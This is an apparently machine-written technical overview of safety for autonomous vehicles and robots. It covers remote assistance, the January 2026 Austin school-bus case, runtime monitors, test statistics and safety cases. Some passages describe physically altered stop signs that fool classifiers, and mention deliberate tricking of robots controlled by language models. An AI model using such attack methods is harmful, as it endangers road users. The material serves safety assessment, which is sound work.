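Requiring both channels to agree makes the pair miss more people than either channel alone. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, mentions a Cruise vehicle that hit a city bus, apparently because camera-based behaviour overrode the lidar's detections. A sensible compromise is to let either channel slow the car but require both for hard braking, unless the object is already too close for slowing to be enough.

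### When stopping adds danger

Stopping a car protects a person in front of it, but a stationary car is a hazard in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing. A robot arm that freezes while pressing a worker against a bench keeps the worker trapped, and a legged robot may fall on someone if its motors lose power.

A stopped car can also hold up people who need to get past. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes robotaxis standing in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford CIS says that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says that hundreds stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. It also reports that a police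 officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day. So many requests for confirmation arrived together that answers came late, which added to the congestion. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. This reduces the stops but leaves more of the decision to the car.

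Driving on slowly to a place where the car blocks nobody is often a better choice. If fog limits reliable visibility to 20 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 32 km/h. The car must first confirm that nobody is beneath or beside it, which Cruise's car failed to do before pulling over in San Francisco.

### One channel drives, one checks and one stops

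Some designs divide these decisions among three channels. Salako and Muhammad use this arrangement as their reference. The driving channel proposes a path and speed. The checking channel examines the driving channel's intermediate results and final proposal, and either allows the proposal or intervenes. A selector then passes the proposal on, rejects it or switches to the fallback channel, which brings the car to a minimal-risk state, such as being stopped at the roadside.

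Suppose the driving channel outputs a dangerous path once in 10,000 hours and the checker catches 99% of these paths. A dangerous path then gets through once in a million hours if the fallback always works, but about once in 500,000 hours if the fallback fails once in 100 uses. The fallback should therefore be simple and have its own power, sensors and stored stopping path.

The checker can plausibly catch 99% of dangerous proposals only if it has its own evidence. If half of those proposals arise because a person is missing from an object list that both channels use, the checker will miss that entire half. A dangerous path then gets through about once in 20,000 hours, only half as often as with no checker.

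A checker can also intervene unnecessarily. In Salako and Muhammad's invented log, a car approaches an object at about 7 metres a second. The checker correctly intervenes at 23.1 metres, intervenes needlessly at 22.4 and wrongly allows the car to continue at 20.9. These errors fall within four consecutive decisions, so a selector that followed each decision separately would alternate between braking and driving on. Holding each intervention for a minimum time would prevent this, but it would also prolong the needless ones.

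### How much time a human needs

In a car with someone in the driver's seat, the software can ask that person to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* puts the average reaction time at about 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 30 metres. The same paper tested two real cars in situations the cars could not handle, and they left their lane about half a second after the takeover request.

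Drivers can also react quickly without reacting well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another study in which drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds. A request to take over therefore suits a motorway exit or roadworks that the car can anticipate, not a sudden hazard.

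A driverless car that needs human help has to get it from someone elsewhere. In remote driving, that person controls the car's movement. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice while the car's software continues to drive. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) bases this distinction on how the person and the vehicle interact, not on whether the remote operator's desk has a steering wheel.

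Waymo's cars can ask remote agents for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, and they respond to requests rather than watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars ask at once, as they might in a power cut, the last one waits about three and a half minutes.

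Remote operators start with little knowledge of the scene. In the process described in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator assesses the situation only after receiving the car's request. The operator then has only the data from the cameras and other sensors. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites earlier research in which people watching remote video did poorly at identifying objects, which is the task an operator takes over when the classifier is in doubt.

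Waymo gives a median transmission delay of 150 milliseconds each way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. According to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, delays of this length still carry risks for people who drive remotely. For an agent who only answers questions, thinking time matters more than transmission delay. If the agent takes five seconds and the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres a second has moved 8.8 metres since the camera recorded the image. Remote advice is therefore much more useful about a parked lorry than about a pedestrian.

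### The school bus in Austin, January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

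The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo's encounter with a school bus. The Waymo was travelling towards the bus in the left eastbound through-lane and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed in the right eastbound through-lane, the agent answered "No".

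The Waymo set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. A car behind followed, bringing the number of vehicles that passed the bus to six. There was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or reported what the agent could see or how long the agent took to answer.

The car's first response was right, but the human agent's answer reversed it. Transmission delay is an unlikely explanation, because the bus was stationary and the agent was in the United States. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off or that the agent couldn't see them. Separate questions, with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would remove that ambiguity.

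The two answers also carry different risks. A wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting for a short time, but a wrong "No" sends it past children. Suppose the car's own evidence gives a 70% chance that the bus has active signals, and agents are wrong 2% of the time in either direction. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} = 0.045$$

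or one in 22. A second agent who also answered "No" would reduce it to about one in 1,000, but only if the two agents' errors were independent, and both would have the same images. The car should therefore accept a "Yes" at once and act on a "No" only when its own sensors also stop detecting the signals.

Waymo (2024) says that its software evaluates remote input and stays in control of the driving. All seven companies covered in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case shows that a Waymo does not always do so, though one case can't establish how often. Koopman describes another case, from January 2024, in which a Waymo ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a wrong command. A moped rider with a green light fell, presumably in reaction to the car, and no injuries were reported. Koopman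 argues that such "advice" amounts to a driving decision and that the manufacturer should be responsible for it.

NHTSA is still examining Waymo vehicles that pass school buses after slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### How people respond to prompts

People overlook dangers more often when dangers are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether there was a hazard. Drivers missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in 50%. The effect was smaller when drivers got no feedback on their answers.

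Remote agents have more than a third of a second to answer, so their error rates may be very different. But if nearly all the scenes a car sends them are harmless, agents may come to expect that. None of the seven companies told Markey's office how often their agents help, so outsiders can't estimate this effect. A company could measure it by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into each agent's work, which would also show agents dangerous cases more often.

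Alerts can help when they come early. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026), 46 drivers watched road videos and reported which side a hazard was on. They answered an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when a beep came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beep and the hazard began together. Accuracy stayed above 90%, although it fell by about three percentage points with the earliest beep.

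All those videos contained a hazard, so the result does not show how people respond when the machine is wrong. In an earlier experiment that Song and Wolfe cite, visual cues pointing to the wrong place made drivers much less accurate. A prompt that highlights one object could similarly draw an agent's attention away from a child elsewhere in the picture.

### Separate permission before a robot acts

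According to Or, a command from a robot's learned policy should need separate permission before it reaches the motors, to prevent silent failures. An independent step would check the action, then authorise, modify or block it, switch to a fallback, or refer it to a person. It would also record the evidence so that investigators could reconstruct the decision.

In Or's example, a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map is told to "move to the target pallet". A filter for harmful instructions passes the instruction because it is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the movement because it treats the map as correct. The authorisation step would check whether the map is reliable enough to act on, which neither of the other two does.

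Letting the machine modify an action, for example by slowing down, can avoid many stops. At 1.2 metres a second, Or's robot needs 0.95 metres to stop but has only 0.8 metres reliably clear. By the same formula, it could continue safely at 1.04 metres a second. If the obstacle's position is uncertain by another 0.3 metres, the safe speed falls to 0.66 metres a second.

Or's paper reviews other researchers' work and does not test a complete system. It cites, among other results, that RoboGuard, a safety layer for robots controlled by language models, cut unsafe actions from 92% to below 2.5%. That supports checking commands separately, but the tests involved people deliberately tricking the robot into harmful actions, not robots with a wrong map. An authorisation step can also approve a dangerous movement if its own evidence is wrong.

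The main argument against it is the cost of needless refusals. Or lists seven kinds of check, covering the instruction, the robot's picture of the world, physical limits, timing, site rules, the fallback and the record, and an action must pass them all. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of good actions, independently of the others, the robot refuses

$$1 - 0.99^7 = 6.8\%$$

of them. A robot that proposes ten actions a minute would then refuse about 41 good ones an hour. If each refusal stops work for 30 seconds, the robot loses about 20 minutes of every hour, and its operators have a strong reason to switch the checks off. To keep needless refusals to one an hour, each check could wrongly reject only about one good action in 4,200.

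Worry about false alarms has already weakened protection on the road, where it led Uber to delay its car's emergency braking. Evidence on how false alarms affect people's response to warnings is mixed. Song and Wolfe cite repeated findings that false alarms make people less likely to respond, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings even though more than 20% were false. Warehouse operators probably have less patience with false stops than drivers have with false warnings, because a stop interrupts work and a warning only takes a moment's attention.

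Designers can reduce the pressure to disable the whole check by slowing the machine instead of stopping it where that is enough, and by letting operators override one stop at a time. They also need to know which stops were needless. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. To find out, engineers have to replay the recorded scene in simulation without the braking, and the result depends partly on how the simulation assumes other people would have moved.

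## Testing the classifier before release

Before release, a developer has to show that the classifier stays within its error limits. Lower limits take more testing to verify, and the evidence from a large test is easy to overestimate.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester shows the classifier $n$ pedestrians, each independent of the others, and it misses none. If its true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

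$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a tester needs three million encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. If the classifier misses one pedestrian during the test, the tester needs 4.7 million encounters to support the same claim, and if it misses two, 6.3 million.

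The camera in the hypothetical city car may miss at most one pedestrian in 250,000. Confirming that it meets this limit takes a test with 750,000 pedestrians and no misses. The limit for the whole car is one miss in 5 million crossings, which takes 15 million crossings without a miss to confirm. At five crossings an hour, that is three million hours of driving.

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of one in three million, a third of a one-in-a-million limit, has only a 37% chance of getting through three million encounters without a miss. A classifier exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions that are all at the limit, each on its own data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer should therefore test the chosen version again on fresh data. In Hawkins' stop-sign example, people who took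 no part in development create the final test set.

### Why consecutive frames count only once

Recording three million video frames is much easier than recording three million different pedestrians. A camera running at 30 frames a second records that many frames in about 28 hours. If each pedestrian stays in view for three seconds, those frames show only about 33,000 people. As with the faded stop sign, errors tend to cluster in frames of the same person.

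A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent trials that the frames are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of frames per pedestrian and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in frames of the same pedestrian. $\rho$ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the classifier gets each person's frames either all right or all wrong. The table applies the correction to three million frames without a miss.

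| Correlation | Independent trials | 95% upper bound on misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 66,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

If a test produces no errors, the tester can't measure how correlated errors on the same pedestrian are, so the safe choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each pedestrian once. Errors on different pedestrians may also be correlated. A thousand people filmed on one wet evening through the same dirty lens share most of the conditions that could cause a miss. The bound on the miss rate also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, so a test on 300,000 pedestrians by day provides no evidence about the miss rate at night.

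### The mileage argument

The same arithmetic applies to whole vehicles. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. The United States then had 1.09 traffic deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. The years in the table are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

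| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| Rate shown to be lower, if it really is 20% lower | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

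The 275 million figure also comes from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. The figure in the third row is for a test that must also have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and also needed other methods, such as simulation and scenario tests. They noted that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, showing that the miss rate is below one in a million takes only 0.7 million encounters without a miss, so an assessor should ask which confidence level a developer used.

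The argument is still a standard reference, for example in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), but fleets have grown. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode between 2009 and 2015. By June 2026, the cars of its successor Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Quartz (2026) reported over 220 million in March, so the fleet covered roughly 50 million miles in three months, which would have taken Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars more than two years. At Waymo's pace, driving 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would take about 55 years.

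The required distance also shrinks when the improvement is larger. A fleet that halves the death rate needs about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Waymo reports differences in injury crashes that are statistically significant and far larger than 20%, so the mileage problem is largely solved for injuries with a fleet of that size, but not for deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 national rate would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

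The vehicles drove these miles after release, using many versions of the software. If a developer changes the software every month, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter drives about 17 million on each version. A new classifier starts with none, so its developer has to argue from other evidence that it is at least as good as the old one.

### A log of 50,000 checks

Salako and Muhammad ask what an assessor can conclude from a log of a monitor's checks on driving plans. In their invented example, the monitor checks 50,000 plans, raises two false alarms, and misses two cases where it should have intervened. The table gives the simple 95% upper bounds, assuming the checks are independent.

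| Failures | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misses (2) | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| False alarms (2) | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Both (4) | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 5,500 |

These rates are per check, not per dangerous situation. If 500 of the 50,000 plans were actually dangerous, the monitor missed one in 250 of them, with an upper bound of about one in 80. If only two were dangerous, it missed both, and a monitor that never intervened would have missed no more. An assessor therefore needs to know how many of the plans were actually dangerous.

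Somebody also has to label each decision as right or wrong, which is possible on a large scale. In a US government trial of vehicle-to-vehicle warnings, analysts used video and recorded vehicle data to sort events into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and events where the system correctly gave no alert. Salako and Muhammad assume that such labels are correct.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

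The rule of three does not account for what an assessor knows before the test, such as how carefully the developer worked and how similar classifiers performed. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which is a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as those beliefs allow. Salako and Muhammad developed a version of this method.

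1. State the claim, for example that the monitor fails in fewer than $b$ of its checks, and the confidence required, here 95%.
2. State the defensible beliefs. In their example, the assessor is 90% sure that the monitor meets its engineering target $t$, about one failure in nine billion checks. The assessor also believes that misses and false alarms each have a rate of at least $10^{-15}$, because no real classifier is perfect.
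3. Consider every prior that fits these beliefs and choose the one least favourable to the claim. It puts the 90% on the rates within the target that make the observed results least likely, and the other 10% on the rates above $b$ that make them most likely.
4. Update that prior with the results. If $a$ is the 90%, and $L_{\text{good}}$ and $L_{\text{bad}}$ are the chances of the observed results under the two sets of rates, the remaining confidence is

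$$\frac{a\,L_{\text{good}}}{a\,L_{\text{good}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{bad}}}$$

5. Accept the claim if this is at least 95%.

With no failures in $n$ checks, the formula reaches 95% confidence when $n$ is about $0.75/(b-t)$. For a claim of fewer than one failure in a million, that is 750,000 clean checks, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. The number is this low because the assessor starts out 90% confident. Starting at 50% would require 2.9 million checks, almost as many as the rule of three. Being 90% sure that a neural network has a failure rate of one in nine billion is a very strong belief, so anyone reviewing such a claim should recalculate it with a weaker starting belief.

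With the same beliefs, a single failure raises the requirement under this method from 750,000 clean checks to about 21 million. For the log with four failures in 50,000 checks, the method gives a bound of only about one in 450, far worse than the simple bound of one in 5,500. Four failures in so few checks practically rule out a rate of one in nine billion, so a sensible assessor would conclude that the original belief was wrong and start again with a different one.

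### When the log omits the type of failure

As Salako and Muhammad found, even this method can give far too optimistic results if the log does not separate misses from false alarms, although the omission makes no difference until the first failure.

Suppose the assessor can defend a minimum for the total failure rate but not for misses and false alarms separately. A monitor that meets its target might then never miss. A recorded miss rules out that possibility, and on the most sceptical view the assessor's confidence falls to zero and no amount of clean operation can restore it. If the log records only "one failure" without specifying its type, the same assessor can get back to 95% confidence with enough clean operation, because every monitor under consideration fails occasionally.

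Separate minimum rates of $10^{-15}$ make recovery possible whether or not the log gives the failure's type. After about 900 billion clean checks and one failure, the assessor needs about ten trillion more clean checks if the log gives the type, and roughly ten billion if it doesn't. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making ten checks a second, would take about a year to make the first 900 billion. In tests of a few million checks, the same formulas give nearly the same requirement with and without the type. The thousandfold gap is therefore a problem for large fleets, but relying on an unjustified minimum rate is a risk in a test of any size.

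An assessor with an unlabelled log can still get a conservative estimate by repeating the calculation for every possible split of the failures and using the worst result. Four unlabelled failures have five possible splits, from no misses to four.

Salako and Muhammad also examined what happens if the assessor doubts that checks are independent. At first, confidence rises with each check the classifier passes. If any doubt about independence remains, confidence eventually peaks and then falls towards zero, because a very long run without failures could also mean that the car has stayed in easy conditions. More miles on the same quiet streets therefore stop helping after a while, and the developer has to test somewhere else.

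### Scenarios, simulation and importance sampling

Ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments, so developers also create them. In a scenario test, they specify a situation, such as a child stepping out between parked cars, and vary details such as speed, distance and light. The test can take place on a track or in simulation. Waymo compares its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

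The developer calculates an overall failure rate by multiplying each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario occurs, then adding the products. This requires realistic frequencies and a nearly complete list of scenarios. Suppose the listed scenarios cover 99.9% of encounters, and the car fails in one in a million of those. If it fails in 1% of the remaining encounters, they add one failure per 100,000 encounters overall, ten times as many as the listed scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that developers need better statistical grounds for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust a simulator.

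A simulator can run millions of encounters, but the result applies to the simulated world. If rendered pedestrians are sharper than real ones, the classifier will miss fewer of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some real effect, such as glare on a wet lens, that makes the classifier miss one pedestrian in 1,000. That possibility alone adds an expected miss rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

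or one in 100,000, however many simulated encounters the developer runs. To reduce it, the developer has to film real encounters, rebuild the same ones in the simulator and check that the classifier makes the same errors in both.

Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by running rare situations far more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each failure counts with a weight of $f(x)/g(x)$, where $f(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs on the road and $g(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose a child runs out in one of 100,000 real encounters but in half of 10,000 simulated ones. If the car hits the child in 50 of those 5,000 runs, the estimated collision rate is

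$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 50 \times \frac{0.00001}{0.5} = 10^{-7}$$

or one in ten million encounters. With ordinary sampling, the developer would need about 500 million runs to see 50 such collisions. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously at the moments that matter and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

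The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of children running out. If they run out in one of 10,000 encounters, the collision rate is ten times higher than calculated. Importance sampling also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to test for dangers that nobody has thought of. The other 5,000 runs show ordinary encounters, and if none of them ends in a collision, the collision rate in such encounters could still be as high as about one in 1,700 by the rule of three. The figure of one in ten million therefore covers only collisions with children who run out.

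### Raising the fog until the classifier fails

A robustness test gradually adds fog, blur or darkness to images that the classifier handles well, until the classifier no longer meets its requirement. A designer can then compare this limit with the operating domain. Hawkins' haze limit of 0.5, up to which the stop-sign network kept its score of 0.90, came from such a test. The testers used DeepCert, a tool that combines ordinary tests with formal verification. For a given image, formal verification can prove that no amount of haze up to some level changes the classifier's answer, including the levels between those that a tester would try.

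A haze setting has to be translated into something a car can measure. In a common model, a setting of 0.5 means that half of each pixel's value comes from the original image and half from a uniform fog colour, so half of the contrast remains. In real fog, contrast falls with distance. If visibility $V$ is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, the share left at distance $d$ is

$$e^{-3d/V}$$

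When visibility is about 350 metres, a sign 80 metres away keeps half of its contrast. If Hawkins' setting works this way, that corresponds to a setting of 0.5, and the classifier meets its requirement at 80 metres only in fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the setting for the same distance would be 0.91, far beyond the tested limit. A slower car can wait until the sign is 40 metres away, where a setting of 0.5 corresponds to visibility of about 170 metres.

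Real fog also scatters headlights and wets the lens. A uniform colour doesn't reproduce these effects, so the developer should confirm the limit with some images of real fog. The limit is also an average, so the network can score 0.90 at a setting of 0.5 even though it fails to recognise faded signs at 0.2. An assessor should ask at what setting the network fails to recognise the worst few per cent of signs.

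Performance doesn't always decline steadily, as the Honda's night results for white clothing showed, so a tester who checks only the ends of a range could miss a failure in the middle.

Hawkins also wants evidence that the classifier finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The example includes no results for human drivers, and a mean average precision of 0.90 doesn't provide this evidence because that metric isn't used to measure drivers' eyesight. Testers could compare the two directly by showing people and the classifier the same approach to a sign and recording the distance at which each first recognises it.

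### Deliberately altered signs

Besides conditions such as fog, a classifier might face people who deliberately look for its weaknesses. Small changes to a traffic sign that human drivers would ignore can make a network misread it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a stop sign so that a research classifier took it for a different sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues found that detectors mostly recognised altered stop signs when the camera's distance and angle changed.

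Wang, Xie and colleagues later tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). The attacks worked every time against some functions of some systems, but they did not carry over well from one system to another, and overall they succeeded much less often than academic results had suggested.

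One likely reason is memory. Many commercial systems keep a sign in memory after recognising it, until the car has passed the place where it applies. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an alteration has to work almost without interruption from the moment the sign becomes visible. If it worked in 84.8% of frames, independently, the chance of hiding the sign in 30 frames in a row would be

$$0.848^{30} \approx 0.007$$

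or less than 1%. Errors in successive frames are related, so the real chance would be higher, but still well below 84.8%. Memory has the opposite effect on a false sign, which may need to fool the system only briefly to be remembered. Success rates also differ because laboratory researchers often know the network they are attacking, while a commercial system is closed to them. A car that carries a map of stop signs has another source of evidence.

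The low average is little help to a developer whose car is one of those that fail every time. Statistical bounds do not help either, because they assume that situations occur at their natural frequency, whereas someone who alters a sign can choose a one-in-a-million case and leave it at a junction for every passing car. Developers therefore need to test altered signs separately, on the complete vehicle, and record a result for each approach to a sign rather than each frame.

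### Which errors lead to collisions

Most scores developers use in training weight every missed frame equally, although only some misses affect the driving. Suppose a person steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The camera takes ten frames a second, and the car reacts half a second after the first detection and brakes at 7 m/s². The table shows what happens if the detector misses the first few frames.

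| Frames missed at the start | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | No collision |
| 6 | 14 km/h |
| 8 | 24 km/h |
| 10 | 32 km/h |

Whether missed frames cause a collision depends on when they occur, which a frame-level score does not measure. In a case where the car can still stop after five missed frames but not after six, a detector that misses the first six causes a collision. A detector that finds the person in the first frame can safely miss the next ten if the car keeps braking, yet it would get a worse frame-level score. The score is useful for finding networks that are clearly bad, but it cannot rank two good ones by safety.

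Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, weight errors by how much they change the planned path. They run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detector's, and measure the difference between the two sets of likely positions for the car:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_t(\text{true objects})\,\|\,p_t(\text{detected objects})\big)$$

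$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the sum runs over the next several moments. The score is high for a missed pedestrian in front and almost zero for a missed parked car far behind. When this score disagreed with standard metrics about which errors were worse, human judges agreed with it 79% of the time, though this doesn't show that it predicts collisions.

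Faults in the planner also distort the measure. Uber's software in Tempe did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With a planner like that, correcting a wrong label might barely change the path, so the error would look harmless. An assessor should use a planner that responds properly to people, or measure the physical consequence directly, as in the table.

Developers can use simulation to test how a car handles perception errors, by putting errors into its picture of the world and counting the collisions that follow. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a framework for this that doesn't depend on which component made the error. A developer can delay a detection by one frame at a time, move a pedestrian by half a metre or delete the pedestrian for a second, and find out which errors the rest of the car can handle without a collision. The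 results depend on the speed, the road and the braking rules, so the developer has to repeat the test when any of them changes.

Runtime monitors also need testing before release. Farid and colleagues, as described by Salako and Muhammad, test a monitor for path forecasts on the forecasting errors that affect the driving task. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, record simulated drives and replay them with the monitor switched on, because the monitor can prevent an accident or change how it unfolds. A monitor that catches 90% of a classifier's errors might prevent few collisions if the other 10% are the late detections of people close to the car.

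## Making and judging the safety case

A developer with good test results still has to explain why those results are good enough for a particular car or robot in a particular place, and someone else has to look for faults in that explanation. The explanation is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, argument and evidence

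A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "This delivery robot's pedestrian detector is safe enough for dry pavements in daylight." No single test can support a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into narrower ones, for example that the detector misses at most one pedestrian in 250,000 and that the robot stops if its camera fails. Test reports and design records are the evidence for the narrow claims. In the argument, the developer explains why the evidence supports the narrow claims and why those claims together establish the broad one. Developers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence.

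The argument needs as much checking as the evidence. A report that a detector found 750,000 adults without a miss may be accurate, but it does not support a claim about children. Salako and Muhammad point to an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which such doubts, known as defeaters, are an explicit part of the case. If a case records no doubts, probably nobody looked for them. The developer can answer the doubt about children by testing on children, or by limiting the robot and the claim to a warehouse that admits only adults. If neither is possible, the doubt stays on record and the assessor decides whether the system is acceptable anyway.

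Small doubts also add up. If a broad claim depends on 20 narrow ones and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, assuming the doubts are unrelated.

### Standards for vehicles and robots

The main standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them.

| Document | Subject | Uncertainty | Monitoring and people |
|---|---|---|---|
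| ISO 26262:2018 | Faults in car electronics and software | Failure rates for hardware only | Rates how easily a driver could prevent harm |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Sound systems that perform inadequately | Search for dangerous situations nobody has listed | Foreseeable misuse, checks during operation |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Machine learning in road vehicles | Requirements for managing it | Field data, regular review of the argument |
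| UL 4600 | The whole case for a vehicle that drives itself | Gaps in the evidence | Safety indicators tracked in use |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their workspaces | Allowance for position errors | Stopping functions, distance from people |
| ISO 13849-1:2023 | Safety functions in machine controls | Dangerous failures per hour | Automatic checks for faults |

ISO 26262 applies when a camera loses power, while ISO 21448 applies when the camera works but the network doesn't recognise someone in a wheelchair. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so a safety case based only on these two standards would not cover deliberately altered road signs.

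ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to machine learning. Its chapter on assurance arguments covers the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning. According to Hawkins, whose stop-sign example follows the document, every test of an AI component needs a pass mark. Developers must also tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle about any conditions in which the network falls short, so that the team can add another sensor or keep the car out of those conditions. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", an early form of standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision.

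UL 4600, a US standard, lists many topics that a safety case should cover, which helps an assessor notice what a developer left out. It does not set an acceptable accident rate.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, and it relies on standards such as ISO 13849 for the reliability of safety functions. The usual ISO 13849 calculation does not count cases where a classifier misses a person while working normally. A robot maker therefore has to cover these misses in a separate part of the safety case, and can borrow methods from ISO 21448 for this.

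### The law in late 2026

| Rule | Binding? | Monitoring in use | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | From January 2027, where countries apply them | Manufacturer monitors and reports, car stores data | Benchmark is a competent and careful human driver |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Some learning machines must record safety decisions | A supervisor can stop autonomous mobile machines remotely |
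| EU AI Act | Yes, but mostly not directly for cars or machinery | Logs and monitoring after sale | People must be able to override or stop the system |
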